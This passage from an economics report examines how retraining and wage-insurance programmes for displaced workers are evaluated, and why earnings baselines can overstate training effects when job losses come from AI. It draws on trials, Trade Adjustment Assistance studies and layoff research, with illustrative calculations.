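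Press accounts give slightly different averages, possibly because effects shrink with time. Work Shift, a newsletter on education and employment, reports gains of about two points and $800 a year. The Stochastic Parrot's *The Programs That Work Screen Out Four in Five Applicants* (2026), a machine-written summary of the review, gives an employment gain of 2.8 points in the second year and 1.7 points in the third to fifth years for programmes that were mainly training. All these estimates are positive and small.

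An effect of $1,000 a year is $250 a quarter. In the WIA records that Andersson and colleagues studied, the earnings of people who did not train rose by between $2,100 and $2,600 a quarter in the three years after registration. Together, these figures imply that about nine-tenths of a typical trainee's rise from an entry baseline would have happened without training. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different people and different years, but it agrees with the examples above that an entry baseline can make an average programme look about ten times as effective as it is.

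The trials cover a limited range of courses and people. According to Work Shift, the review left out apprenticeships and community colleges, so it doesn't contradict the gains that Leung and Pei found among laid-off workers who went to college in Ohio. The courses lasted six months on average and prepared people for jobs such as nursing aide, IT support technician and welder. Most participants were young or had low incomes, and few were experienced workers who had lost a well-paid job. Roodman and Massenkoff caution that skilled professionals may need years of retraining to regain their previous incomes.

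Retraining could have either a larger or a smaller effect on such workers. They have usually finished school and held a job for years, which should make a demanding course easier to complete. But they also give up more pay while they study and already have skills employers value, so a six-month certificate may add little. In the matched comparisons by Andersson and colleagues, dislocated workers had worse results from training than people in the Adult stream. No US trial has tested retraining on a large group of people who lost established jobs to AI.

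Trials also miss any effect that trainees have on other people's chances. Suppose 200 applicants, split evenly between a treatment group and a control group, compete for 120 vacancies, and 60 people in each group would find work without a programme. If training helps five people in the treatment group win jobs that five people in the control group would otherwise have got, 65 people in the treatment group and 55 in the control group will find work. The trial would show a gain of ten percentage points, although the number of people in work is still 120.

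This hardly matters when a small programme operates in a large city with plenty of jobs. It could matter a lot if AI put many thousands of similar workers out of work at once, because they would compete for the same openings. Roodman and Massenkoff conclude that the average effect would be too small to make much difference to persistently high unemployment. Competition between workers would make the effect even smaller.

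### Sector programmes

A few programmes have done far better than the average. Sector programmes choose an industry with strong demand for workers, design the training with its employers and place people directly into jobs there. Work Shift reports that some have raised pay by $5,000 to $10,000 a year.

Two of the best-known programmes tested in this way are Project QUEST and Year Up, which Harry Holzer describes in Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?*. Project QUEST began in San Antonio in 1992 and helps community college students earn qualifications in fields such as healthcare. Year Up gives young people who have finished high school six months of training in fields such as information technology, followed by a six-month internship. Trials found that Project QUEST still raised earnings after as many as 11 years, and that Year Up's effect was still large after five years, with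 no sign of fading. Gains that last this long are hard to attribute to mean reversion, because any temporary shortfall in either group's earnings should have disappeared by then.

In 2021 the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government service that rates studies in education, reported that Project QUEST had no effect on employment or earnings over any period. Holzer objects that the service left out the newest results, looked only at the third, fifth and seventh years, and counted an effect as zero if it narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. He is right about the last point, because an imprecise estimate is not an estimate of zero. But his proposed threshold of 10% would produce more false positives, especially when researchers check many years.

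Copies of successful programmes have often disappointed. The Valley Initiative for Development and Advancement, which organisers in southern Texas modelled on Project QUEST, clearly increased the number of people who earned qualifications but had no significant effect on earnings after three years. Holzer thinks higher earnings will almost certainly follow, because qualifications like these usually raise earnings. The forecast is reasonable, but it relies on comparing people who earned qualifications with people who did not, and the trial was meant to provide better evidence than such comparisons.

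Good programmes may be difficult to copy partly because they take years to build relationships with employers. Chetty and colleagues found that effects varied substantially between locations and over time even within a single programme, and that the largest gains came where more participants got jobs in the target industry. Those gains lasted after people had left their first job, which suggests that they were not due only to a lucky first placement.

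Sector programmes also admit applicants selectively. They often require applicants to read and do arithmetic at the level of a 15-year-old, and turn away people they judge unreliable. The Stochastic Parrot reports that four leading programmes accept about one applicant in five. The trials hold the lottery among people who have already passed the screening, so the screening does not bias them, but the results apply only to people who would pass.

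Screening makes before-and-after figures especially misleading. A programme that looks for capable people with low current earnings tends to pick people who are earning less than they usually do or soon could. Suppose that two programmes each add $500 a quarter to participants' earnings. Without help, participants would have gained $1,000 in the first programme, which takes anyone, and $3,000 in the second, which screens applicants. The second programme would report a rise of $3,500 and the first a rise of $1,500, even though the training added the same amount in both.

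Experienced workers displaced by AI would often pass the screening, so these programmes could suit some of them better than ordinary courses. But the target jobs may not last. Information technology has been one of the main fields for sector training, and trials of people hired before AI could do much of that work cannot show what the same course is worth now.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Workers who lost jobs to foreign trade are a closer match to those who may lose jobs to AI, because many had spent years in occupations that then shrank. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, found that the way the Department of Labor handled petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance was similar to a lottery.

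Each petition went to an investigator, and some investigators approved more petitions than others. Two groups of workers from the same industry could therefore have different chances of getting help only because different investigators handled their petitions. Like lottery winners and losers, both groups had just lost their jobs and would recover to some extent.

The calculation has two steps. Suppose that a strict investigator approves 50% of petitions and a lenient one approves 70%, and that workers whose cases go to the lenient investigator earn an average of $10,000 more over the next ten years. The effect of approval is

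difference in earnings ÷ difference in approval rates = $10,000 ÷ 0.20 = $50,000

The division is necessary because most workers would have received the same decision from either investigator, so the whole difference in earnings must come from the 20% whose decision depended on the investigator. This assumes that investigators affect workers' earnings only through their decisions. The method would fail if, for example, lenient investigators tended to handle petitions from regions with more jobs.

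Hyman applied this approach to about 300,000 workers, using Census Bureau records that tracked them across employers. Approved workers lost about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but after ten years their total earnings were about $50,000 higher than those of similar workers who had not retrained. That total includes the early loss, so their later gains must have been around $60,000. About a third of the return came from higher wages and the rest from more time in work. The 2022 Census Bureau version of *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* repeats the main results.

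The yearly gains had disappeared by the tenth year, when approved workers had the same annual income as the others. Hyman thinks the new skills went out of date. In support, he found that the gains faded only in states where training was short, and that 62% of the courses led to vocational qualifications, which usually take less time than a college degree. This evidence is only suggestive, because states with longer courses probably differ in other ways too. The gap could also have closed because workers without help gradually moved into equally good jobs.

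The programme's measured effect therefore depends on when an evaluator looks. During training it appears to cost workers money, a few years later it appears to be a great success, and after ten years it appears to have done nothing. Only the total over the whole period shows whether the programme was worthwhile, and even then the gains and costs are fairly close. Benefits averaged $10,000 a year for two years of training and $15,000 a year in extended unemployment insurance, so someone who used both for two years received about $50,000. Hyman estimates a rate of return between zero and 9.1% a year, and regards this as a lower bound because many approved workers did not take up all the help.

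TAA also seems to have helped people leave declining places and industries. In areas with high unemployment, it made workers about 30 percentage points more likely to move to a different local labour market and about 50 points more likely to change industry. If AI removes most jobs of one type in a region, help with making these moves may be more valuable than a higher wage in the same line of work.

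### A matched evaluation with the opposite result

An earlier evaluation for the Department of Labor was much less favourable. Peter Schochet and colleagues (2012) matched people who took up TAA with similar people who claimed unemployment insurance but not TAA, and found that the programme did little to get people into work or study. Hyman calls the result mostly negative but gives two reasons for caution, both of which Schochet and colleagues had acknowledged.

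One is timing, because the workers in the study lost their jobs shortly before the 2008 recession. TAA participants could spend two or three years in training, so many came back to a very weak labour market, while the people they were matched with could take jobs before it collapsed. Matching on past earnings cannot correct for this difference in when the two groups looked for work. The study also followed workers for only four years, which left little time for the training to raise their earnings.

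The other is that participants may have differed from their matches in ways the data did not show. As in the Ohio study of college courses, the comparison group may have contained too many people who found work quickly, which would make TAA look worse than it was. Hyman's design avoids this problem because investigators ruled on petitions for whole groups of workers, regardless of any individual worker's prospects.

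Hyman's estimate is probably the more reliable of the two, but it describes workers whose petitions could have gone either way and provides little evidence about workers whose factory had obviously moved abroad. It also measures the combined effect of training and income support. Hyman argues that the training produced the lasting gains, partly because he found no sign that workers on TAA had put off looking for a job, but the design does not separate the two effects. He leaves open whether the results would apply to future workers displaced by trade or automation.

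An AI version of TAA might well receive many borderline petitions, because a firm that adopts AI has often cut its budget or lost customers at the same time. This makes Hyman's workers a better guide to workers displaced by AI than they may seem. They are a worse guide to job prospects after displacement, because manufacturing workers could move into growing service industries that AI may also affect.

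### Wage insurance

TAA's wage insurance has an even simpler source of near-random variation, because only workers aged 50 or over could claim it. A 49-year-old is much like a 51-year-old, so a sudden jump in earnings or employment at the age limit is probably an effect of the benefit. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive (2024) used this comparison in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*. Workers on both sides of the limit had recently lost jobs to trade, so without the benefit their earnings would have dipped and recovered in much the same way.

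Eligible workers went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. Shorter periods without work explained most of the gain. Hyman, Kovak and Leive also calculate that the benefit paid for itself, through higher tax payments and lower spending on other support. Workers just under 50 could still use TAA's training and income support, so the estimate measures what wage insurance adds to those benefits.

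Wage insurance can raise total earnings even when it appears to fail on a wage-recovery measure. Suppose the claims processor, who used to earn $15,000 a quarter, can either take a job that pays $10,500 a quarter after two quarters or wait four quarters for one that pays $11,000.

| | Takes the first job | Waits for the second job |
|---|---|---|
| Quarters worked in the first two years | 6 | 4 |
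| Total earnings over two years | $63,000 | $44,000 |
| Quarterly pay after two years | $10,500 | $11,000 |
| Shortfall from the old job | 30% | 27% |

The first choice leaves her $19,000 better off after two years, not counting any insurance payment. The better-paid job pays $500 more a quarter, so it would take another nine and a half years to make up the difference. An official who compared only her final pay with her old pay would conclude that waiting had been the better choice.

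The evidence comes from people close to age 50 who had other jobs available to them. Wage insurance pays nothing to people who cannot find work. If AI sharply reduced the number of openings, a benefit that made people search faster would mostly change who got hired.

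## How far earnings recover after different kinds of job loss

The error in each baseline depends on how much of a displaced worker's earnings loss is temporary. Several studies have followed people for years after a layoff and compared them with similar workers who kept their jobs. The loss in the first year is roughly the sum of the temporary and lasting losses, and the loss that remains many years later is mostly lasting.

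### Long-serving workers in Pennsylvania

The pioneering study, *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993), used quarterly earnings records for 5% of Pennsylvania's workers from 1974 to 1986. The displaced workers had spent at least six years with a firm and left it between 1980 and 1986, when its workforce was at least 30% below its late-1970s peak. Most people who leave such a firm have lost their jobs for economic reasons, not for poor work. The comparison group stayed with one employer throughout.

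Displaced workers' earnings began to fall about three years before they lost their jobs. By the last full quarter of employment, earnings were about $1,000 below the expected level (in 1987 dollars), and temporary layoffs explained about half of this early decline. Earnings then dropped sharply, partly recovered over the next few quarters, and after about the third year stopped catching up with those of workers who had kept their jobs. *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (1993), a companion article by the same team, reports an average loss of 40% of 1979 earnings in the first year and 27% in the fifth, so about two-thirds of the first-year loss remained.

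The measured recovery for people who left at the end of 1981 depends a lot on the baseline. They earned an average of $21,868 a year in 1974–1979, $20,258 in 1981, $15,669 in 1982 and $19,759 in 1986.

| Comparison for 1986 earnings | Apparent change |
|---|---|
| Own earnings in 1982, the first year after the layoff | +$4,090 |
| Own earnings in 1981, the year of the layoff | −$500 |
| Own average earnings in 1974–1979 | −$2,110 |
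| Expected earnings if they had kept pace with workers who stayed | −$5,200 |

The first comparison shows a rise of 26% in four years. But workers who never lost their jobs gained about $3,020 over the same years, so only about $1,070 of the rise was mean reversion. The second comparison suggests an almost complete recovery, but these workers were earning about a fifth less than they probably would have without the layoff. The estimated loss for the whole sample would also have been nearly 50% smaller with only one year of earnings before the layoff, according to a 1992 working-paper version of the study.

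Jacobson and colleagues left out the quarter or so of displaced workers who never again had earnings in Pennsylvania, because some had moved away or become self-employed. Including them would have raised the estimated losses by about 15 percentage points. But the comparison workers kept their jobs until at least 1986, which made them luckier than a typical worker, so the method may exaggerate the displaced workers' losses.

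Losses also varied widely by industry. In the fifth year they were 40% for workers from primary metals, such as steel, and 3.5% for those from finance, insurance and real estate. This gap largely disappeared when Jacobson and colleagues compared displaced workers only with people still employed in the same industry. Both losses were then about 25%. Pay was rising quickly for people who stayed in finance, so a displaced finance worker could fall well behind former colleagues while keeping up with the average Pennsylvanian. Office workers displaced from a shrinking finance industry would have much less protection.

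### Layoffs in recessions and expansions

Western Pennsylvania in the early 1980s was an unusually bad place to lose a job. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) used nationwide Social Security records for 1974 to 2008. It followed men aged 50 or under who had worked at least three years for an employer of 50 or more people and left when it cut its workforce by at least 30%. It compared them with similar men who stayed with their employers that year and for the next two.

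Men who lost their jobs in a recession earned 39% less than expected in the first year, compared with 25% for those who lost them in an expansion. The gap never closed. A layoff cost an average of 1.4 years' pay over 20 years if national unemployment was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years' pay if it was above 8%, with future earnings discounted at 5% a year.

In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited*, Couch and Placzek (2010) found a similar pattern after mass layoffs in Connecticut. They attributed the larger losses in Pennsylvania to its unusually high share of displaced workers who claimed unemployment insurance, since losses in both states were concentrated among claimants.

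| Displaced workers | First-year loss | Later loss | Share of the first-year loss that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, 1980–1986 | 40% | 27% after five years | About 68% |
| US men, recessions | 39% | 15–20% after 10 to 20 years | 38–51% |
| US men, expansions | 25% | About 10% after 10 to 20 years | About 40% |
| Connecticut | Over 30% | Up to 15% after six years | Up to half |

The figures in the last column are only roughly comparable, because the follow-up periods differ and some losses fade very slowly. But much of the difference between the first row and the others is probably real, because later research cited by Davis and von Wachter found that the Pennsylvania losses had not faded much even after ten years.

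For someone who used to earn $15,000 a quarter, like the claims processor, these averages imply a temporary shortfall of about $1,900 to $3,600 a quarter and a lasting loss of about $1,500 to $4,000. (Her $5,000 lasting loss in the earlier example is larger than any of the averages, though smaller in percentage terms than the metalworkers' loss.) The average effect of training in randomised trials is about $250 a quarter. Although much of a displaced worker's loss is lasting, the temporary part can be 8 to 14 times the effect of an average course. The lasting part distorts a comparison with pre-layoff earnings about as much, in the opposite direction.

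The temporary part of the loss also fades slowly. Davis and von Wachter found that men who lost their jobs when unemployment was 5% had an average loss of about 18% in the third year. If the first-year loss was 25%, including a lasting loss of 10%, the temporary part shrank from 15% to 8% over two years. In the earnings model, this implies a ρ of about 0.92, compared with no more than about 0.8 for the low-income trainees in CETA. Only about 28% of the temporary part would fade within a year. This calculation is rough because it combines figures for slightly different groups of men.

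Annual averages also hide a quick rebound in the first months, when people go from no pay to some pay. Someone who enrols with no pay therefore has a larger temporary shortfall than those averages suggest. Huckfeldt, in *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions*, describes a rapid recovery in displaced workers' hours. But Woodbury and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses*, found that hourly wages dropped when workers lost their jobs in the Great Recession and recovered "sluggishly at best". A programme that enrols people while they are out of work and checks their earnings a year later will therefore record mainly the fast part of the recovery, the return to work.

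### Import competition

Most layoff studies include every cause of job loss, but *Trade Adjustment* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2014) isolated the growth of imports from China and measured its effect on American workers between 1992 and 2007. The researchers grouped workers by their industry before the surge, so that later job moves could not affect the grouping. Because US imports also depend on American demand, they used the growth of China's sales to eight other rich countries to isolate the part caused by China's own expansion.

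Over the 16 years, manufacturing workers in a heavily exposed industry (75th percentile) lost an average of 46% of a year's pay compared with those in a lightly exposed industry (25th percentile). That is only about 3% a year, but the average includes people who kept their jobs. If the whole loss had fallen on one worker in four, each would have lost nearly two years' pay, close to the average loss from a mass layoff in Davis and von Wachter's study.

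The cumulative figure cannot distinguish a deep, short setback from a shallow, permanent one, so it does not directly show how much of the loss was temporary. The pattern of job moves gives some indirect evidence. High-wage workers usually changed employers with little loss of earnings and were more likely to leave manufacturing. Low-wage workers tended to move to other manufacturing industries, where they again faced Chinese competition. These workers may lose earnings again before recovering from the first setback, and a series of temporary losses can then look like one lasting loss.

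### New technology

The closest parallel to job loss from AI is a layoff in an occupation that technology is changing. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) measured how quickly online job advertisements in each occupation added requirements for computer and software skills between 2007 and 2017, and linked this measure to a national survey of displaced workers. Workers from the occupations where these requirements grew fastest lost the most earnings, and technological change accounted for 45% of the average decline in earnings after job loss. For example, an average decline of 20% would have been 11% without the technological change.

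In a summary for the Stone Centre, Braxton and Taska attribute the result to people who left the most exposed occupations. These workers lacked the skills that employers in their old occupation wanted, so they moved to lower-paying occupations that still used the skills they had.

The survey asks people about their current earnings only once, so it cannot show how earnings recover over time, and the 45% does not measure the share of a loss that lasts. The mechanism suggests that much of the technology-related loss would persist, because outdated skills do not become valuable again with time. It is also a reason to expect retraining to help, since a course can teach the missing skills.

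Other explanations for lasting losses are less favourable to retraining. Woodbury and colleagues point to the loss of specialised skills or an unusually good match between worker and employer, and found that generous employers explained only 11% of the average loss. Jacobson and colleagues found that manufacturing workers who returned to exactly the same industry were still 16.5% behind in the fifth year, while those who left manufacturing were 38% behind. The workers who returned presumably had skills their new employers could use, so a course in those skills would have helped them little. If they lost a good match, help finding another might do more.

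Two studies that measure occupational change differently both link it to larger losses. Sarah Bana compared American workers who lost jobs in the same state and year, and found that those from shrinking occupations were out of work longer and earned less when they found a job. *This Job Ain't What It Used to Be* (Ivanov, 2024) found that after plant closures in Germany, workers lost more if their occupation's tasks had changed a great deal since they entered it.

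A technology can harm experienced workers even when it creates jobs in their occupation. *Technology and Labor Displacement*, by Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, compared the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks to distinguish technologies that replace labour from those that make it more productive. Labour-replacing technologies predicted lower earnings and more job loss for workers of all kinds. Technologies that made labour more productive raised employment and total pay in an occupation, but its older and highly paid workers tended to lose earnings. Rising employment in an AI-exposed occupation would therefore be weak evidence that its existing workers were safe.

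Swedish evidence is more reassuring on average. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) estimated that people whose occupations declined lost no more than 2% to 5% of their total earnings between 1986 and 2013. Over those 28 years, that is roughly half a year to a year and a half of average pay. They used employment forecasts for each occupation to identify declines that workers had not anticipated, then compared the affected workers with similar people in other occupations, as they explain in a 2019 summary. The lowest-paid workers in each declining occupation lost considerably more.

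The Swedish and American results are compatible because they cover different groups of workers. Edin and colleagues averaged over everyone who started in a declining occupation, including people who stayed until retirement or left for a better job. Braxton and Taska studied only people who had been displaced. When an occupation shrinks over decades, many of its workers can leave through retirement or voluntary moves, so fewer suffer the losses that follow a layoff.

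### Employment in AI-exposed occupations

No published study appears to have followed the earnings of people who lost their jobs because of AI, so it is unknown how much of their loss is temporary. Even identifying these people is difficult. A Brookings review of the research warns against relying on employers' explanations, because blaming layoffs on AI makes employers look better than admitting they hired too many people after the pandemic.

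The evidence so far concerns employment. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford use records from ADP, a payroll processor. Work Shift reports that, in their August 2026 update, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among people of similar age in less exposed occupations. A year earlier the gap was 13%. Because the 19% is a gap between two groups, employment in the exposed occupations need not have fallen by that much. For example, if employment in the less exposed occupations had grown from 100 to 110, a 19% gap would mean that employment in the exposed ones had fallen from 100 to about 89.

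The update does not establish that AI caused the gap. The 2025 version found very little difference by AI exposure among older workers, which would fit a slowdown in hiring better than layoffs. If so, many of those affected are not displaced workers. A graduate who never gets a first job as a programmer has no pre-layoff earnings to measure recovery against, and may not appear in any study of earnings after job loss.

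Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag found nearly the opposite in 2025. In the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households, unemployment had risen less for workers in occupations more exposed to AI. The result held, with small differences, for several measures of exposure. But the survey's sample is much smaller than ADP's, so it can't show much about narrow age groups. It also classifies unemployed people by their last job, so it can't assign an occupation to people who have never worked. Both findings could be correct if employers were hiring fewer beginners while keeping most of their experienced staff.

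Job advertisements raise a different doubt. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that vacancies fell more in occupations more exposed to AI, as one would expect if AI were replacing workers, but the decline began in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. They think rising interest rates explain it better. Morgan Frank and colleagues found similar timing. This is good evidence that something other than ChatGPT started the decline, but AI could still have contributed later. Both studies appeared in early 2026, so they cover little of the period in which the gap for young workers widened from 13% to 19%.

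### Which exposed workers could best absorb a job loss

Without earnings data on people displaced by AI, researchers have to predict their prospects from what happened after other layoffs. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, describe an index of this kind for 356 occupations, which cover about 96% of the US workforce. It has four parts:

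- workers' savings and other easily sold assets, after debts;
- how far their skills would transfer to other occupations, with more weight on those the government expects to grow;
- how densely populated the places where they work are;
- the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

They then looked at the 37.1 million people in the quarter of jobs with the highest AI exposure.

| Capacity to adapt | Highly exposed workers | Share of the group | Share expected if capacity and exposure were unrelated |
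|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 26.5 million | 71% | 50% |
| Below the median but above the bottom quarter | 4.5 million | 12% | 25% |
| Bottom quarter | 6.1 million | 16% | 25% |

On average, highly exposed workers are better placed than the rest of the workforce. Software developers, lawyers and financial managers score well. About 86% of the 6.1 million workers with low capacity are women, and many of the 6.1 million are office clerks, secretaries and receptionists. This group makes up a larger share of employment in smaller cities, especially college towns and state capitals in the Midwest and Mountain West.

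Earlier studies of job loss support parts of this ranking. Davis and von Wachter found that displaced men in their fifties lost 24% of their expected earnings over the next ten years, while men in their thirties lost 8% over 20 years. Autor and colleagues found that high-wage workers coped well with import competition. But Kogan and colleagues found that even technologies that helped an occupation as a whole tended to reduce the earnings of its best-paid members, which is a reason for caution about well-paid professionals.

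Manning and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence behind the index comes from local layoffs, after which other employers still wanted the same skills. If AI reduced demand in several related occupations at once, a worker's transferable skills would be worth less, and the number of available jobs could matter more than any personal trait. The index also gives everyone in an occupation the same score, although a 30-year-old network engineer in San Francisco and a 56-year-old who has spent a whole career at one small firm have very different prospects.

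Workers with a high score may still recover their earnings slowly. Manning and colleagues cite research finding that people with more savings took longer to find work but found jobs that suited them better, while people with little money had to accept worse jobs. Suppose a lawyer takes nine months to find a job at the old salary, while a receptionist takes a job at two-thirds of the old wage after one month. A follow-up at six months would show the receptionist at 67% of previous earnings and the lawyer at zero. At twelve months, the lawyer would be at 100% and the receptionist might still be at 67%.

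## What changes when AI causes the job loss

If AI caused the job loss, measuring wage recovery from earnings at the start of training would probably still overstate the benefit of training. A worker replaced by AI still sees her earnings drop to a low point, and they would partly recover without training. The overstatement would be smaller if AI had permanently lowered the value of her skills. The measure could instead understate the benefit if pay in her field kept falling, or if she enrolled while still on full pay. For a young person who never gets a first job, neither earnings at the start of training nor earnings before job loss are much use as a baseline, because there is no earlier pay to recover.

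The table uses the earnings model to show the rough sizes involved. All its figures are illustrative, and in each row the course raises earnings by $500 a quarter.

| Illustrative case | Quarterly earnings at entry | One year later | One year later without the course | Change from entry baseline | Share of pre-layoff baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting loss | $5,000 | $10,060 | $9,560 | +$5,060 | 67% |
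| Pay keeps falling | $5,000 | $8,060 | $7,560 | +$3,060 | 54% |
| Enrols on notice | $15,000 | $10,060 | $9,560 | −$4,940 | 67% |
| Never hired | $0 | $10,000 | $9,500 | +$10,000 | None |
| Quick recovery | $5,000 | $13,940 | $13,440 | +$8,940 | 93% |

### A lasting fall in the value of old skills

Suppose the claims processor loses her $15,000 job because insurers now use AI for most of the work. Her experience is worth $4,000 a quarter less to any employer, and this loss is permanent. Another $6,000 of the fall is temporary, and a share ρ = 0.7 of it remains from one quarter to the next. She therefore enters the programme earning $5,000. Four quarters later she earns

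$15,000 − $4,000 − (0.7⁴ × $6,000) + $500 ≈ $10,060

Her gain over the entry baseline is about $5,060, which overstates the programme effect by a factor of ten. Against the pre-layoff baseline, she has recovered 67% of her pay, compared with 64% if she had not taken the course, so this measure barely shows the benefit.

If the whole $10,000 fall had been temporary, her gain would have been about $8,100. Because some of the loss is lasting, the error from using the entry baseline is 40% smaller, but it is still far larger than the effect that baseline is meant to measure.

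The result also depends on how quickly the temporary part fades. The figures for mass layoffs in the previous section implied a ρ of about 0.92. At that value the gain after a year would be about $2,200, still more than four times the programme effect, and she would have recovered only 48% of her old pay.

Early evidence suggests that recovery from this kind of job loss may be slow. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Goldman Sachs economist Pierfrancesco Mei's analysis of the government's displaced worker survey. People displaced from AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. In the example, an extra 10% of trainees without work would cut the average gain from $5,060 to about $4,050.

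Mei's results cover people laid off from exposed occupations for any reason, so they don't isolate the effect of AI. The survey took place in January 2026, and the one-year figure is probably based on few people. But the differences are about as large as those Goldman found after earlier waves of technological change. In data going back to 1979, people who lost jobs to technology had slower earnings growth than other displaced workers for years afterwards, and a persistently higher risk of losing work again.

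### Pay that keeps falling

The calculation so far treats the lasting loss as complete by the time the worker enrols. AI might instead continue to improve while she is on the course, so that her old skills lose value throughout the follow-up period. Writing G for the growth in the lasting loss since entry, the formula becomes

Change from the entry baseline = β + (1 − ρᵏ)d − G

where β is the programme effect, d the temporary shortfall at entry and k the number of quarters since then. If the claims processor's lasting loss grows from $4,000 to $6,000 over the year, G is $2,000. Her gain shrinks to about $3,060 and her share of her old pay to 54%, although the course helped her exactly as much as before.

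A longer follow-up would make the programme look steadily worse if the loss kept growing by $500 a quarter. These figures are also illustrative.

| Quarters after entry | Lasting loss | Earnings | Change from entry | Share of old pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $6,000 | $8,060 | +$3,060 | 54% |
| 8 | $8,000 | $7,150 | +$2,150 | 48% |
| 12 | $10,000 | $5,420 | +$420 | 36% |
| 16 | $12,000 | $3,480 | −$1,520 | 23% |

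After three years, the entry baseline gives nearly the right answer, but only because growth in the lasting loss happens to cancel the mean reversion. After four years, the lasting loss has grown enough to make a useful course look harmful.

Such a long decline is unlikely unless AI lowers pay across many occupations. A worker can usually move to a job that AI has not affected, and the pay there limits how far her earnings fall. If such jobs paid $9,000 a quarter, her lasting loss would be at most $6,000, and after three years her earnings would still be about $4,420 above her entry baseline. The error would reverse within a year only if the value of her skills fell by more than 40% after she enrolled.

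The example also assumes that the course adds a constant $500. A course that took her out of the declining field would add more as pay there fell. If it spared her the whole further loss of $2,000, its effect would be $2,500, and her recorded gain over the entry baseline would be $5,060, the same as for a course that added $500 in a field where pay had stopped falling.

There is little sign so far that pay is falling in this way. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that firms had adjusted mainly through employment and hardly through pay. However, the pay of people who keep their jobs can hold steady while those who lose them have to accept less, so the pay of new hires is a better guide. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the average pay of newly hired 22- to 24-year-olds grew nearly 4% less in the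 most exposed fifth of industries than in other industries. For those aged 35 to 44, the difference was about 1%, which could easily be chance. The researchers added this exploratory check after seeing their first estimates, so the result is a reason to keep watching pay but not yet evidence of a general decline.

### Workers who enrol before their pay drops

The entry baseline's error can also reverse if people enrol early, as with the earlier example of the worker who signed up straight after her layoff. If the claims processor enrolled while under notice and still earning $15,000, and earned the same $10,060 at follow-up, both baselines would give a loss of $4,940.

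Few participants at present are still employed but under notice when they start. Only about 211,000 of the roughly 23.8 million periods that Jacobs and Canedy studied, or 0.9%, began this way. The number could grow if employers announced AI layoffs well in advance and public programmes contacted the affected staff immediately.

Early enrolment also complicates matching. An evaluator who matches on recent earnings will find people in steady $15,000 jobs, most of whom won't lose them. That comparison would make the course seem to have lowered the claims processor's earnings by nearly $5,000 a quarter. A fair comparison needs people who were under notice at the same time, and earnings records alone do not identify them.

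### Young people who are never hired

AI may harm many people who don't have jobs. Lichtenberg reports that Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded in August 2026 that employment in occupations exposed to AI had adjusted mainly through reduced hiring of young workers, with little increase in separations (people leaving their jobs).

Suppose a graduate who cannot find work as a junior programmer enrols in a course while earning nothing, and a year later earns $10,000 a quarter. Without the course, the graduate would have earned $9,500, so the programme effect is $500. The gain over earnings at enrolment is $10,000, twenty times that effect, and the percentage gain is undefined because the baseline is zero. Most of the rise comes from starting a working life, not from mean reversion.

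A graduate's past pay does not show the lasting harm. If junior programmers used to start on $13,000 a quarter, the graduate has lost $3,000 a quarter compared with someone who finished the same degree a few years earlier. Without using the graduate's past pay, an evaluator could estimate the harm from that earlier group and the programme effect from graduates of the same year who did not take the course.

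Large evaluations tend to leave out people with no prior earnings, because Jacobs and Canedy's index and the main sample in *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* both require an earnings record from before entry. If AI kept more young people out of work, the published results could look stable even as they covered a smaller share of young jobseekers.

It is not clear how many people AI has left without work. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026, when graduates are entering the labour market. The rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, and did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. A broader rate that included those who wanted a job but were not looking was nearly two percentage points higher, but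 it did not rise significantly either. This is good evidence against a sudden, large rise in graduate unemployment. It can't rule out a shift into worse jobs, because a graduate working in a café counts as employed.

### If displaced workers recover quickly

Job loss from AI may resemble past technology shocks, with most people soon back in similar work. In January 2026, Fortune reported a forecast by Goldman economists that AI would displace 6% to 7% of jobs over the course of its adoption but raise unemployment by only about 0.6 percentage points, or one million people, at the peak. They expected new occupations to absorb workers, because only 40% of today's workers are in occupations that existed 85 years ago. eWeek's *Goldman Sachs* describes a similar forecast of "frictional" unemployment, a temporary rise of half a percentage point while displaced workers search and retrain.

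In this case the entry baseline would still overstate the programme's effect, probably by more than in the example with a lasting loss. Suppose that only $1,000 of the claims processor's $10,000 fall in pay is permanent and that the temporary part halves every quarter. After a year she earns $13,940, which is 93% of her old pay. Her gain over the entry baseline is $8,940, nearly 18 times the programme effect. The pre-layoff baseline would be much less misleading than in the earlier example.

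The forecast of low unemployment could hold even if displaced workers recovered slowly, so it is weaker evidence of quick recovery than it seems. Six to seven per cent of US jobs is around ten million. If these losses were spread evenly over ten years and each person took a full year to find work, about one million of them would be unemployed at any time. The forecast also doesn't indicate what the new jobs would pay.

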